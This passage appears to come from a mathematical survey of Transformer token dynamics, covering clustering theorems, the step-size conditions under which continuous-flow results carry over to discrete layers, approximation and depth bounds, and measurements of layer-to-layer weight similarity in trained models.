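For uniform attention, where every weight is $1/n$, Altafini also has a global theorem. Tokens converge to $v_1$ or $-v_1$ from almost every start if $\eta<1/(2\lVert V\rVert)$, where $\lVert V\rVert$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $V$. He also requires $\eta$ to be below the local threshold, but this is redundant because the local threshold is always larger. In the example, the global theorem needs $\eta<\tfrac16$, while the local threshold is 1. He derives the global condition by showing that an energy falls in every layer, but he expands the change in energy only to second order in $\eta$ and ignores the higher-order terms, so the exact constant is less certain than the local threshold.

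Altafini adds that $V$ need not be symmetric, as long as $\lambda_1$ is real and exceeds the real parts of the other eigenvalues. That is enough for the flow, but a layer needs a further condition on the step size. The factor for a complex eigenvalue $\lambda$ is $|1+\eta\lambda|/(1+\eta\lambda_1)$, which is below 1 when $|\lambda|\le\lambda_1$ and otherwise only if

$$\eta<\frac{2(\lambda_1-\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda)}{|\lambda|^2-\lambda_1^2}.$$

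With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda=\pm3i$, the limit is 0.25. At step size 1, merged tokens near $v_1$ spiral away from it.

### Softmax and opposite clusters

With softmax attention, Altafini proves only local consensus, for tokens that start near $v_1$. He shows that polygonal equilibria are unstable, but bipartite ones can be stable. In his simulations, stable bipartite equilibria were rare and attracted only tokens that started very close to them.

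Opposite clusters are common for other matrices. With $Q^\top K=\beta I$ and $V=\mathrm{diag}(1,0.5)$, the same calculation as above shows that two tokens at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ are stable when $\tanh\beta>0.5$, or $\beta>0.55$. As $\beta$ grows, each token attends almost only to itself and moves to the nearer pole, so the probability that two random tokens end up at opposite poles approaches one half. For ten tokens, the chance that all start on the same side is 1 in 512. In *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures*, Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025) likewise report that how many starting arrangements lead to opposite clusters depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix.

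With several heads, Altafini replaces $V$ by the sum of the heads' value maps, including the output matrix. If this sum is symmetric and meets the same conditions, consensus at its leading eigenvector is locally stable. He has found no stable bipartite equilibrium in this case, analytically or numerically.

### Hardmax attention

As $\beta\to\infty$, each token gives all its attention to the token with the highest score, or splits it equally between tokens tied for the highest score. This rule is called hardmax. *Clustering in pure-attention hardmax transformers and its role in sentiment analysis* (Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua, 2024) studies it with tied weights, a symmetric positive definite score matrix and $V=hI$ with $h>0$. Each layer also divides every token by $1+h$ for normalization, so it moves each token a fraction $\gamma=h/(1+h)$ of the way towards its highest-scoring token.

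They prove that if the tokens start distinct and nonzero, each converges to one of finitely many points on the boundary of a convex polytope. They call a token a leader if at some layer it attends only to itself. Leaders reach their final positions after finitely many layers, and these positions are the polytope's vertices. For example, tokens at −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1 on a line end at −1, 0 and 1. The theorem matches the polytope result for the flow with $V=I$ and no projection onto the sphere. It holds for every step size $h>0$ but gives no convergence rate.

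The choice of normalization matters here because, if the tokens lay on the unit sphere and the score matrix were the identity, every token would score highest with itself and no token would move.

Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe*, obtain rates by recognising the hardmax layer as the Frank-Wolfe method, which minimises a function over a convex set. At each step the method approximates the function by a linear one, finds the point of the set where the linear function is smallest, and moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way there. Here the function is $-\tfrac12\langle x,Bx\rangle$, where $B$ is a symmetric score matrix, and the set is the convex hull of the current tokens. The gradient at token $x_i$ is $-Bx_i$, so the method moves $x_i$ towards the point $y$ of the hull with the largest $\langle Bx_i,y\rangle$. A linear function on a hull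 is largest at a vertex, and every vertex is a token, so $y$ is the highest-scoring token.

If $-B$ is positive semidefinite, the function is convex and the tokens move towards the origin. With $\gamma=2/(t+2)$ in layer $t$, the function value at every token is at most

$$\frac{2}{t+1}\,\lambda_{\max}D^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $-B$ in the first layer and $D$ is the initial diameter of the hull. The hull must contain the origin at every layer, and the value matrix must shrink like $2/t$ with depth. For $B=-I$ and $D=2$, 60 layers guarantee only that each token is within about 0.5 of the origin.

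If $B$ is positive definite, the function is concave and the tokens move outwards. If every vertex of the initial hull also scores higher with itself than with any other vertex, the vertices stay where they are, and every other token moves in a straight line towards the vertex it scores highest with, unless it starts on a border between two vertices' regions. Each layer multiplies the token's remaining distance to that vertex by $1-\gamma$. For $h=1$ this factor is 1/2, so ten layers cut the distance about a thousandfold. Such hardmax clusters can therefore form within the depth of an ordinary network.

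### Finite β: merging at every step size

At finite $\beta$ the clusters eventually merge. Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet state this for $V=hI$ and sufficiently small $\gamma$, but a short argument removes the restriction. Suppose that all tokens start within a distance $R$ of the origin and $B=I$. Each new token is a weighted average of the old ones, so no token ever leaves the initial hull. Every attention weight is then at least $e^{-2\beta R^2}/n$. So every new token contains at least a share $\gamma e^{-2\beta R^2}$ of the plain average of all tokens, which is the same vector for each of them. The largest distance between two tokens must therefore shrink by a factor of at most

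$$1-\gamma e^{-2\beta R^2}$$

in every layer, for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\beta=1$, $R=1$ and $\gamma=1/2$, 24 layers reduce it to at most 19% of its initial value. At $\beta=10$ the same guarantee needs about a billion layers to reduce it by a factor of $e$.

This slow bound is consistent with the long-lived groups of the flow. Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet prove that tokens reach the neighbourhood of their vertices in a number of layers that doesn't grow with $\beta$, and stay there for a time exponential in $\beta$. The proof is for a random version of attention, in which a token moves towards a single token drawn with the softmax probabilities, whereas a real layer moves it towards the softmax-weighted average. The guaranteed probability of reaching the vertices is $1-\beta^{-1/8}$, which reaches 90% only at $\beta=10^8$. They say that this polynomial bound may be coarse.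 The guarantee on staying there also needs a small step. For a spatial accuracy of 0.1 and a hull of diameter 2, $\gamma$ can be at most 0.025. In their two-dimensional simulations of ordinary softmax attention at $\beta=10$, the groups also formed, lasted and then merged, with or without a feed-forward block.

### Which continuous results carry over

Geshkovski and colleagues remarked that their results for the flow also hold for discrete layers. Whether that is true at step size 1 depends on the statement:

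| Statement about the flow | Status for layers of finite step size | Condition on the step size |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one hemisphere merge ($V=I$) | Holds by the averaging argument | None |
| Tokens settle on a polytope ($V=I$, no projection onto the sphere) | Theorem for hardmax | None |
| Consensus at the leading eigenvector is locally stable | Theorem for symmetric $V$ | $\eta<2/\lvert\lambda_1+\lambda_d\rvert$ if $-\lambda_d>\lambda_1$ |
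| Almost every start leads to one cluster on the sphere | Theorem for uniform attention; the softmax theorem is local | $\eta<1/(2\lVert V\rVert)$, by a second-order estimate |
| Separate groups last exponentially long in $\beta$ | Theorem for randomly sampled attention | Small $\gamma$ |

For the first row, we can divide each token by its component along the direction $u$ that defines the hemisphere. Each layer then replaces every rescaled token with a weighted average of the rescaled tokens, with positive weights, so the argument above applies at every $\eta$ and for any bounded $Q$ and $K$. The proof for almost every start instead uses an energy that increases along the flow. A small enough step also increases this energy, but how small depends on $\beta$ and the number of tokens, so the remark alone does not cover step size 1.

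The conditions on the product $\eta V$ appear when $V$ has eigenvalues that can reverse or rotate a token. If $V$ is a positive multiple of the identity, a layer only averages and cannot overshoot.

### Tied layers without end and trained stacks

Even at the correct step size, most of these theorems describe infinitely many identical layers. The per-layer factors show how far a finite stack gets. With $\eta=1$ and leading eigenvalues 2 and 1.9, differences between nearly merged tokens shrink by a factor of 3 in each layer, while the cluster's distance from the leading eigenvector shrinks by only about 3%. After 24 layers the tokens have merged, but 44% of that distance remains. When Altafini runs his model with ALBERT's weights, he also sees the tokens merge before the cluster aligns with the leading eigenvector.

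If the weights differ between layers, merged tokens have no fixed eigenvector to approach, but the calculation for differences still works. Attention gives nearly equal tokens nearly equal outputs, so to first order a layer changes the differences between them only through the normalization, which divides the differences by $|x+\eta Vx|$. Tokens that are already close therefore move closer in any layer where adding the attention output lengthens them, and may move apart where it shortens them. If every output is at right angles to the token and 0.3 times as long, 24 layers reduce the differences to at most 36% of their initial size and 60 layers to at most 8%. The same holds with several heads, but a feed-forward block can stretch the differences again.

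With different weights in each layer, a designer can also choose where tokens merge. Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2025), in *Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers*, construct weights that send $N$ given input sequences exactly to $N$ given output sequences. The construction uses $2M+3N$ blocks, where $M$ is the total number of output tokens. For two sentences with three missing words in total, that is 12 blocks, regardless of sentence length. Attention collapses the tokens of each sequence, and feed-forward blocks move the collapsed tokens to their targets. The construction requires sufficiently sharp attention.

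## Approximation guarantees and the depth they require

Most of the theorems so far describe where the tokens go for given weights, whereas an approximation guarantee, such as the one from Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua's construction, states that there are weights that produce a desired output.

### Approximation, interpolation and control

A class of networks has the universal approximation property if, for every continuous target function on a bounded region and every error $\varepsilon>0$, some network in the class stays within $\varepsilon$ of the target. The error can be the maximum or an average over the region. Interpolation, often called memorization, requires one network to map each of only finitely many given inputs to its given output.

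A differential equation with an adjustable term, called the control, is controllable if, for every starting point and endpoint, some control steers the first to the second. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, treat a network's weights as the control. This is harder than the usual control problem because a network applies the same weights to every input, so one control has to steer all the starting points at once.

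For residual networks without attention, they report that suitable weights send almost every finite set of inputs exactly to its targets. They also report that $2\max(a,b)+1$ neurons per layer are enough for universal approximation with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs, which is nine neurons for four inputs and four outputs. The activation function must satisfy a condition, as tanh does. Neither result gives an upper bound on the depth.

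The single-cluster theorem and an approximation guarantee can both hold for the same equation. In the attention flow at $\beta=0$, two tokens that start at right angles are 6 degrees apart by time 3. If the value matrix then switches from $I$ to $-I$, every velocity changes sign and the tokens retrace their path, returning to right angles at time 6. The theorem does not cover this flow because the weights change. Different tokens never coincide at a finite time, so later weights can pull them apart again. Clustering under tied weights therefore does not limit what a network with different weights in each layer can compute.

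Ordinary layers can also separate tokens, though without retracing the path. At $\beta=0$, a layer with step size 1 and value matrix $-I$ subtracts the average of the two tokens from each of them. After normalization, the tokens are exactly opposite, whatever their initial angle.

### Steering tokens by switching weights

Geshkovski, Rigollet and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Measure-to-measure interpolation using Transformers*, use this freedom to build a general construction. Their flow moves tokens on the sphere using one attention head and a feed-forward term. The weights are constant between jumps, which are called switches. Each input is a distribution of tokens, either a finite prompt or a continuous distribution.

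Given $N$ different input distributions and $N$ different targets, they prove that one schedule of weights brings every input within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of its target, at any chosen horizon $T$. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The dimension $d$ is at least 3. On a circle, the feed-forward term cannot move one token past another.
- Some point of the sphere lies outside all the inputs, and some point lies outside all the targets. They show how to remove this assumption with more work.
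- For each pair, some map carries the input onto the target. Three equally weighted tokens cannot form two points of equal weight, for example. With $n$ tokens and $m$ target points, grouping the tokens as evenly as possible leaves an error of order $m/n$.

The construction needs attention because a feed-forward block treats a token the same way in every input. If the same token occurs in two inputs whose targets do not overlap, it has to move to two different places. Attention can do this because its output depends on the other tokens.

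The first stage uses this dependence to separate the inputs. Set the score matrix to zero, so that every token receives the plain average $m$ of its own input, and set $V=\alpha\alpha^\top$ for a unit vector $\alpha$. Each token then moves with velocity

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\langle\alpha,m\rangle\,P_x\alpha.$$

Suppose one input has the average $m=(0.8,0,0)$, another has $m=(0.6,0.3,0)$, and $\alpha=(0,1,0)$. The first input has $\langle\alpha,m\rangle=0$, so none of its tokens move. In the second, every token drifts towards $\alpha$ at a rate that starts at 0.3 and grows as the tokens gather. A token in both inputs therefore stays in place in the first and moves in the second. Repeating this with up to $d-1$ directions for each input separates all $N$ inputs. If two averages point the same way, a feed-forward step changes one of them first.

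The second stage moves the separated inputs to their targets. If each target is a single point, setting $V=I$ draws each input's tokens together, by the hemisphere argument for merging. Feed-forward steps then move the $N$ resulting points one at a time. They use ReLU units as gates, which are zero on one side of a plane and push tokens towards a chosen point on the other. To move one point, two gates first collect all the others in a small cap. Two more steps move the point to its target while the cap stays still, and two final steps return the others to their places. Each point therefore requires at most six switches.

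Targets that are not single points may overlap. Geshkovski and colleagues therefore separate the targets as well as the inputs, match the separated inputs to the separated targets, and then run the separation of the targets backwards. This only requires applying the weights in reverse order, with the signs of $V$ and the outer feed-forward matrix flipped. The proof thus uses merging, letting attention pull tokens together and then changing the weights before the merging removes anything the output needs.

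### Counting the switches

The number of switches depends on the targets. The last column drops all constants.

| Targets | Order of the number of switches | $N=1{,}000$, $d=512$ |
|---|---|---|
| One point per input | $dN$ | 512,000 |
| $m$ points per input | $(m+d)N$ | 522,000 for $m=10$ |
| General distributions | Can grow exponentially with $d$ | – |

The result in the second row assumes that the inputs are continuous or have token counts compatible with the targets. The exponential growth in the last row comes from packing each input with small balls and moving their contents one ball at a time.

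A layer has only one set of weights, so a network that copies this schedule needs at least one layer for each stretch of constant weights. Other networks might do the same task with fewer layers. Geshkovski and colleagues consider their counts far from optimal, mainly because their construction alternates between attention and the feed-forward term instead of using both at once. The construction by Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua supports this view, needing 5,000 blocks for 1,000 inputs with one output token each, regardless of the dimension.

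Random inputs may need far fewer switches. If the tokens of each input are independent and uniform on the sphere, the attention flow almost surely merges each input's tokens at a different point. A single set of weights separates all of these points, so the separating stage needs a constant number of switches. The result gives no minimum distance between the points, so two of them may be very close, and the weights that later move them apart grow in inverse proportion to the gap.

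The paper's theorems are about the continuous flow. Geshkovski and colleagues expect the results to hold for discrete layers if the time step is small enough, but they do not prove this or estimate how small the step must be.

### Guarantees for ordinary layers

Other constructions work with layers from the start. He, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, credit the first universal approximation theorem for Transformers to Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019). That theorem covers continuous functions that map sequences of a fixed length to sequences of the same length. The width stays fixed while the depth grows, and the error is averaged over inputs. The number of layers does not depend on the number of examples, but it grows exponentially with the dimension. The proof uses hardmax attention and then approximates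 it with a very sharp softmax, which requires extremely large weights.

A theorem for a fixed length leaves open whether a longer input needs a new network. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024) prove in *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners* that it does not when the target is a function of one token and of the distribution of all the tokens in its context. For each error $\varepsilon$, one Transformer approximates the target to within $\varepsilon$ for every context, whether it has ten tokens, a million or infinitely many. If tokens have $d$ entries and outputs have $d'$, vectors with at most $d+3d'$ entries and $d'$ heads are enough, however small $\varepsilon$ is. For $d=d'=4$, this is 16 entries and four heads.

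The proof starts with simple functions, each of which projects the tokens onto a line and applies one attention head there. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, sums of products of these functions can come arbitrarily close to any continuous target. The feed-forward blocks compute the products approximately by approximating the square function, since $ab=\tfrac12\big((a+b)^2-a^2-b^2\big)$. This argument does not bound the number of terms, so the approximation theorem gives no bound on the depth, the size of the feed-forward blocks, or how large the tokens grow inside the network. It also leaves out normalization.

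The continuity assumption excludes some ordinary tasks, such as detecting whether a particular word occurs anywhere in a prompt of unlimited length. Changing one token in a million hardly changes the distribution of tokens, so a continuous target must give nearly the same output. For causal attention, the theorem also requires that the context vary smoothly with position.

### Depth bounds for Hölder functions

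Bounding the number of layers requires limiting how irregular the target function can be. A function is Hölder with smoothness $\alpha\le 1$ if $|f(x)-f(y)|\le C|x-y|^\alpha$ for some constant $C$, and Lipschitz if $\alpha=1$. He and colleagues prove that a Transformer of fixed width with at most order $\varepsilon^{-d_0/\alpha}$ blocks approximates any such function within an average error $\varepsilon$. Here $d_0$ is the total input dimension, the number of tokens times the entries per token. Their blocks keep the softmax, the ReLU and both residual connections, but have no normalization.

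The network they construct works as a lookup table:

1. Feed-forward layers round each input coordinate to a grid. They have no control over inputs that fall in narrow gaps between the grid cells, which is why the theorem bounds the average error and not the largest.
2. One attention layer gives every token a vector that identifies both the token and the sequence it belongs to. This layer lets the network treat the same token differently in different sequences.
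3. Two feed-forward layers for each entry of the table recognise one of these vectors and write the matching output.

With smoothness 1, two tokens of two entries each and an error of 0.1, $d_0=4$ and the formula without its constants gives $0.1^{-4}=10{,}000$ blocks. With the constants in the proof and $C=1$, the grid has about 150 values per coordinate, or about 500 million cells, and the table takes about 2 billion feed-forward layers.

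The corresponding lower bound on depth uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which a class of functions can produce every pattern of yes and no. If the input region is divided into cells of width about $\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}$, a Hölder function can rise or dip by about $\varepsilon$ in each cell independently. A class of networks that approximates all Hölder functions must therefore reproduce every pattern of rises and dips on about $\varepsilon^{-d_0/\alpha}$ cells, so its VC dimension must be at least of that order. He and colleagues show that the VC dimension of Transformers with fixed width and $D$ blocks is at most of order $D^4$, so $D$ must be at least of order $\varepsilon^{-d_0/(4\alpha)}$, which is 10 in the example.

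The true order of the required depth therefore lies between 10 and 10,000. A sharper bound on the VC dimension could raise the lower figure to at most 100, because even networks without attention reach a VC dimension of order $D^2$. The counting argument also applies more directly to the largest error than to the average error, because a small average error still allows large errors at individual points.

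The lower bound assumes a fixed width. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) shows that two layers are enough to reach any target average error if the feed-forward blocks are wide enough. With the explicit constants in its theorem, the same example requires a hidden width of $10\times 640^4$, or about 1.7 trillion.

| Result | Width | Depth in the example |
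|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of He and colleagues, constants dropped | Fixed | 10 blocks |
| Upper bound of He and colleagues, constants dropped | Fixed | 10,000 blocks |
| The same upper bound with the proof's constants | Fixed | About 2 billion feed-forward layers |
| Jiao and colleagues | About 1.7 trillion | 2 layers |

Accuracy alone therefore requires a large network but not necessarily a deep one. He and colleagues show that the same total size can be divided between depth and width in many ways, with as few as six blocks. None of these constructions treats layers as small time steps, so they neither support nor contradict the view of Transformers as continuous flows.

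### Turning a flow guarantee into a number of layers

A guarantee for a flow becomes a guarantee for a network in two steps. To reach a total error $\varepsilon$, first choose a flow that comes within $\varepsilon/2$ of the target. Then choose enough Euler steps to stay within $\varepsilon/2$ of that flow. With the standard Euler bound, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity and $M$ the upper limit on the acceleration, the number of layers has to satisfy

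$$L\ge\frac{MT}{K\varepsilon}\left(e^{KT}-1\right).$$

Take a total error of 0.02, which leaves 0.01 for the Euler steps, with $T=1$ and $M=1$:

| Lipschitz constant $K$ | Growth factor $e^{KT}$ | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 86 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 160 |
| 5 | 148 | About 1,470 |
| 10 | 22,026 | About 110,000 |

For $K=5$ and 60 layers, the same bound guarantees only that the Euler error is at most 0.25. It also holds only for step size $1/L$, not for step size 1.

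If the weights switch, each stretch of constant weights may need many layers.

For single-point targets, Geshkovski and colleagues bound the size of the weights by order $dN/T+\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In this bound, $KT$ is therefore at least of order $dN$, however short the horizon. For ten inputs in three dimensions, $dN=30$, and $e^{30}$ is about ten trillion, even with every constant set to 1. The real error would probably be much smaller, because the stages that pull tokens together also shrink earlier errors.

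The conversion copies weights from a flow, so it does not cover a finite network trained separately. For that case, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe conditions under which the best weights at each depth also converge to the best weights for the flow as depth grows. One condition is that the continuous weights vary smoothly with time, which excludes weights that switch abruptly, as in the interpolation theorem. Another approach adds a penalty on rapid changes between layers to the training objective.

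### Why the constants can grow

In the table, halving the error $\varepsilon$ doubles the depth for a fixed flow. But a smaller $\varepsilon$ usually requires a different flow, with a different $K$ and $M$, so the depth may not simply double.

Suppose that tokens fill an interval of length 1 and the target consists of two points at distance 1, each with half of the tokens. A flow moves the interval continuously without splitting it, so some tokens must end up between the points. For a Wasserstein error of $\varepsilon$, the share of tokens between them can be at most of order $\varepsilon^2$. The flow therefore has to stretch a piece of length about $\varepsilon^2$ until it nearly spans the gap. A velocity with Lipschitz constant $K$ stretches distances by at most a factor of $e^{KT}$, so $e^{KT}$ must be at least of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of layers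 that the Euler bound requires then grows at least like $1/\varepsilon^3$.

If $K$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, the effect is much worse. With $K=1/\varepsilon$ and $T=1$, the factor $e^{KT}$ is about 22,000 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about $10^{43}$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$. A universal approximation theorem for flows gives a useful number of layers only if it also bounds $K$ and $M$ as functions of $\varepsilon$.

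For single-point targets, Geshkovski and colleagues prove a bound on the size of the weights that grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ as the error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the factor $e^{KT}$ grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$. The bound's constant depends on the inputs, however, and becomes large when points that have to move separately lie close together. For general targets, their theorem doesn't bound the size of the weights. The last stage, which runs the second separation backwards, can also enlarge the matching stage's error by a factor that depends on the last stage's weights, so the matching stage has to be correspondingly more accurate.

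The constants cause less trouble when the target is itself a flow. In *Universal Approximation of Mean-Field Models via Transformers*, Biswal, Elamvazhuthi and Sonthalia (2025) study systems of interacting particles, such as models of flocking. They prove that if a Transformer approximates the velocity of the particles within $\varepsilon$, then the two distributions of particles are at most

$$\varepsilon\,t\,e^{2Kt}$$

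apart at time $t$. In this formula $K$ belongs to the target system, so it does not change as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. It can still be costly. With $K=5$ and $t=1$, a final error of 0.01 requires a velocity error below $5\times10^{-7}$.

In this result, the whole Transformer computes the velocity at one moment, and a numerical solver applies the network again at each time step, so the layers are not time steps. One attention layer and a constant depth are enough to approximate the velocity, but the theorem does not bound the width of the feed-forward blocks.

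Biswal and colleagues also show with an example how pessimistic the exponential can be. They trained a Transformer on a flocking model with 20 particles, then used it to simulate 30 particles. The median error stayed below $10^{-4}$. Position errors grew roughly linearly with time, and velocity errors levelled off.

Constructions made directly from layers avoid the Euler bound, but they can also have extreme constants. In the lookup table, the attention layer must give every token in every grid sequence its own vector. He and colleagues guarantee that these vectors differ by at least about $e^{-p}$, where $p$ grows like the fourth power of the number of grid cells. In the example, $p$ exceeds $10^{38}$. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so it could not distinguish vectors that close together.

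The true differences may be much larger than the guaranteed ones. If they are not, the later layers need huge weights to magnify them. He and colleagues criticise the earlier softmax imitations of hardmax for this reason, and the criticism may apply to their own construction too.

### What a worst-case bound is for

These numbers are arguably not meant to predict the depth of a trained model, and He and colleagues note that their bounds may differ from the scale of real language models. A universal approximation theorem shows that the architecture does not rule out a class of tasks, and its proof can show which component makes them possible. For example, the analysis of overlapping inputs shows that attention can separate them and feed-forward blocks alone cannot.

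The reply is sound, and the lower bound strengthens it. A prompt of 1,024 tokens with 4,096 entries each has about 4.2 million coordinates. At an error of 0.1 and smoothness 1, the lower rate for a fixed width is about 10^1,000,000 blocks, so no network of practical size could approximate every Lipschitz function of such a prompt. Language models work with a few dozen layers, so the functions they compute must be far more regular than the worst function in the class. In the small example, a function that depends on only two of the four coordinates would need a table of 100 entries at the same rate, compared with 10,000 for a function of all four. How regular the functions behind language are must be determined empirically, because a theorem about all Hölder functions cannot establish it.

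The reply also means that one should not use the rates to choose a depth. But He and colleagues suggest this use when they apply their bounds to regression, where a network learns a function from $N$ noisy examples. They balance the approximation error against the error from limited data and obtain a best depth of order $N^{d_0/(4d_0+2\alpha)}$, which they say offers crucial guidance for designing Transformers.

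For $d_0=4$, $\alpha=1$ and a billion examples, this gives 100 blocks. But the figure depends on their bound of order $D^4$ for the VC dimension, which they acknowledge is loose. If the true order were $D^2$, as it nearly is for ReLU networks without attention, the same calculation would give about 4,000 blocks. The accuracy estimate is loose for the same reason. At their rate, it takes about a billion examples to bring the expected excess error down to 0.1, compared with about a thousand at the best possible rate, ignoring constants in both cases.

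## Measurements on trained networks

Many theorems about deep limits assume that neighbouring layers are similar, but language models usually start from independent random weights in every layer. For these theorems to apply, training would have to make neighbouring layers similar, and experimenters have looked for this similarity in the weights and in how tokens move.

### Smooth weights in image classifiers

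Sander and colleagues proved that gradient descent can keep neighbouring layers alike, but only for linear layers. Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the proof to nonlinear layers in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs*. They assume a step size of $1/L$, a smooth activation function, and initial weights that are equal in all layers or vary smoothly with depth. Neighbouring weight matrices then differ by at most $K/L$ throughout a training run of fixed length, and the network converges to a flow. In the proof, the constant $K$ grows exponentially with training time. In their experiments on synthetic data, the largest difference between neighbours shrank like $1/L$, and it grew much more slowly with training time than the bound allows.

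The smoothness of the activation matters, as a one-dimensional example with the ReLU function shows. A network of $2L$ layers is trained to double a positive number. Each layer adds $\frac{1}{2L}\max(0,w_kx)$ to its input $x$, and the initial weights $w_k$ alternate between $-\frac{1}{2L}$ and $\frac{1}{2L}$. Layers with a negative weight add zero and receive no gradient, so their weights never change. The other weights grow together until they are close to $2\ln 2\approx1.39$. The weights of neighbouring layers therefore start $1/L$ apart and end about 1.39 apart, at any depth.

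The smoothness theorem does not apply to networks with rough weights, but they may still approach a flow. In one such network, half of the layers do nothing and the other half all multiply by the same factor, so the stack follows $dx/dt=(\ln 2)\,x$ more closely as it gets deeper.

Marion and colleagues then trained 256-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using the factor $1/L$ and five runs per setting. They judged smoothness by inspecting plots of randomly chosen weights against the layer number.

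| Activation | Initial weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | Same in all layers | 59.8% | Yes |
| None (identity) | Independent | 59.6% | No |
| GELU (smooth) | Same in all layers | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU (smooth) | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in all layers | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

Networks that started from independent weights never became smooth. The only smooth networks with a nonlinear activation were about 6 points less accurate than the matching networks with independent initial weights. They reached only 80.5% on the training images, compared with 89.8%, so they had trouble fitting even the training data. The experiment does not show that smoothness caused the gap, because the two versions also differed in their initial weights. With ReLU, where neither version stayed smooth, the choice of initial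 weights made almost no difference.

### Weights of neighbouring layers in language models

Language models usually combine independent initial weights with smooth activations, the case in the fourth row of the table, so one would expect their weights to be rough. A measurement on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model with 30 layers, is consistent with this. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) computed the change in each weight from one layer to the next, $\Delta_l=W_{l+1}-W_l$, and correlated successive changes. For all seven types of weight matrix, the average correlation was between −0.497 and −0.505.

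He calls this a universal oscillation, in which each layer partly undoes the one before. A simpler explanation is that the weights in different layers are independent. If they all have variance $\sigma^2$, each change $W_{l+1}-W_l$ has variance $2\sigma^2$. Successive changes share $W_{l+1}$ with opposite signs, so their covariance is $-\sigma^2$ and their correlation is exactly $-\tfrac12$.

| How a weight varies with depth | Correlation of successive changes |
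|---|---|
| Smoothly | Close to 1 |
| As a random walk | 0 |
| Independently in each layer | −0.5 |
| Alternating between two values | −1 |

The measurement is strong evidence against entry-by-entry smoothness in this model. It cannot exclude a component that all layers share, because such a component cancels in the differences.

Layers can compute similar functions even when their weights change abruptly from one layer to the next. Reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves its function unchanged but makes its weight matrices look unrelated to the originals. If two layers start from independent weights, we should not expect similar units to be in the same positions.

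Min and Wang (2025), in *DOCS*, compare layers with a similarity index that ignores the order of units. For each unit in one layer, they find the unit in the other layer whose weight vector has the largest absolute cosine with it. The index is the typical size of these cosines, averaged over both directions. In Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, the index falls as the distance between layers grows, except that the first and last layers resemble each other more than their distance would suggest. Min and Wang suspect that this is because both are close to the token embeddings.

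They also find blocks of similar layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, pairs of layers between 7 and 12 score about twice as high as other pairs on one of the feed-forward matrices. Whether this is a strong resemblance depends on the baseline. Each feed-forward block in that model has 14,336 units with 4,096 input weights each, and with so many candidates, the best match between two unrelated random layers would have a cosine of about 0.06.

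The index also misses some differences that matter for the flow. Because it uses absolute values, the value matrices $I$ and $-I$ get a perfect score of 1, although the first makes tokens attract one another and the second makes them repel. The index compares each type of matrix separately, so two layers could have matching input weights and matching output weights but pair them differently. A high score therefore does not establish that two layers have similar velocities.

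*Neural ODE Transformers* builds smoothness into the model by generating all attention and feed-forward weights from neural networks that take a continuous layer index as input. These models perform as well as ordinary Transformers or better across several configurations and datasets. Eigenvalue magnitudes increase in these models, which is evidence against the tied weights that most clustering theorems assume. These results provide little evidence about ordinary training, which does not impose smoothness.

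### Replacing a layer

Wietrzykowski also tested smoothness by replacing one layer's weights with the average of the two neighbouring layers' weights. If the weights varied smoothly with depth, the replacement would change them by only about $1/L^2$ and would hardly affect the output.

He measured the effect on perplexity, which is the number of equally likely next tokens that would make prediction as hard as it is for the model. The original model had a perplexity of 22.6 on the test text. The table groups the 28 layers that have a neighbour on both sides:

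| Increase in perplexity | Number of layers |
|---|---|
| Below 10%, including one slight decrease | 6 |
| 10% to 30% | 12 |
| 30% to 100% | 1 |
| Above 100% | 9 |

The largest effect came from layer 11, where perplexity rose by 63,419%, to about 14,000. The model's weights do not change smoothly through that layer.

The small effects are harder to interpret. The test text consists of only ten sentences. When Wietrzykowski added random noise to the weights of layers 14 and 17, with half the standard deviation of those weights, perplexity fell by 14% and 18% respectively. He concludes that these layers harm the model, but the text may be too short to measure differences of this size. Even a reliable small effect could mean either that the layer resembles its neighbours or that it contributes so little that the residual connection makes up for its loss.

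His tests on several layers at once are less informative. He applied five strategies to nine layers that he had classed as redundant. These include the first and last layers, which have only one neighbour and for which the averaging test shows no change. Adding noise to the last layer raised perplexity to 1,289, so that layer is not redundant. The paper's abstract gives a 49% increase in perplexity for the mildest strategy, multiplying the weights by 0.9, but the table shows 19%.

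Other work suggests that language models tolerate more interference than this. Min and Wang cite experiments by Vedang Lad and colleagues in which models kept high prediction accuracy after the researchers manipulated their layers. This robustness fits the idea of many small steps, but it would also occur if predictions depended mostly on a few layers.

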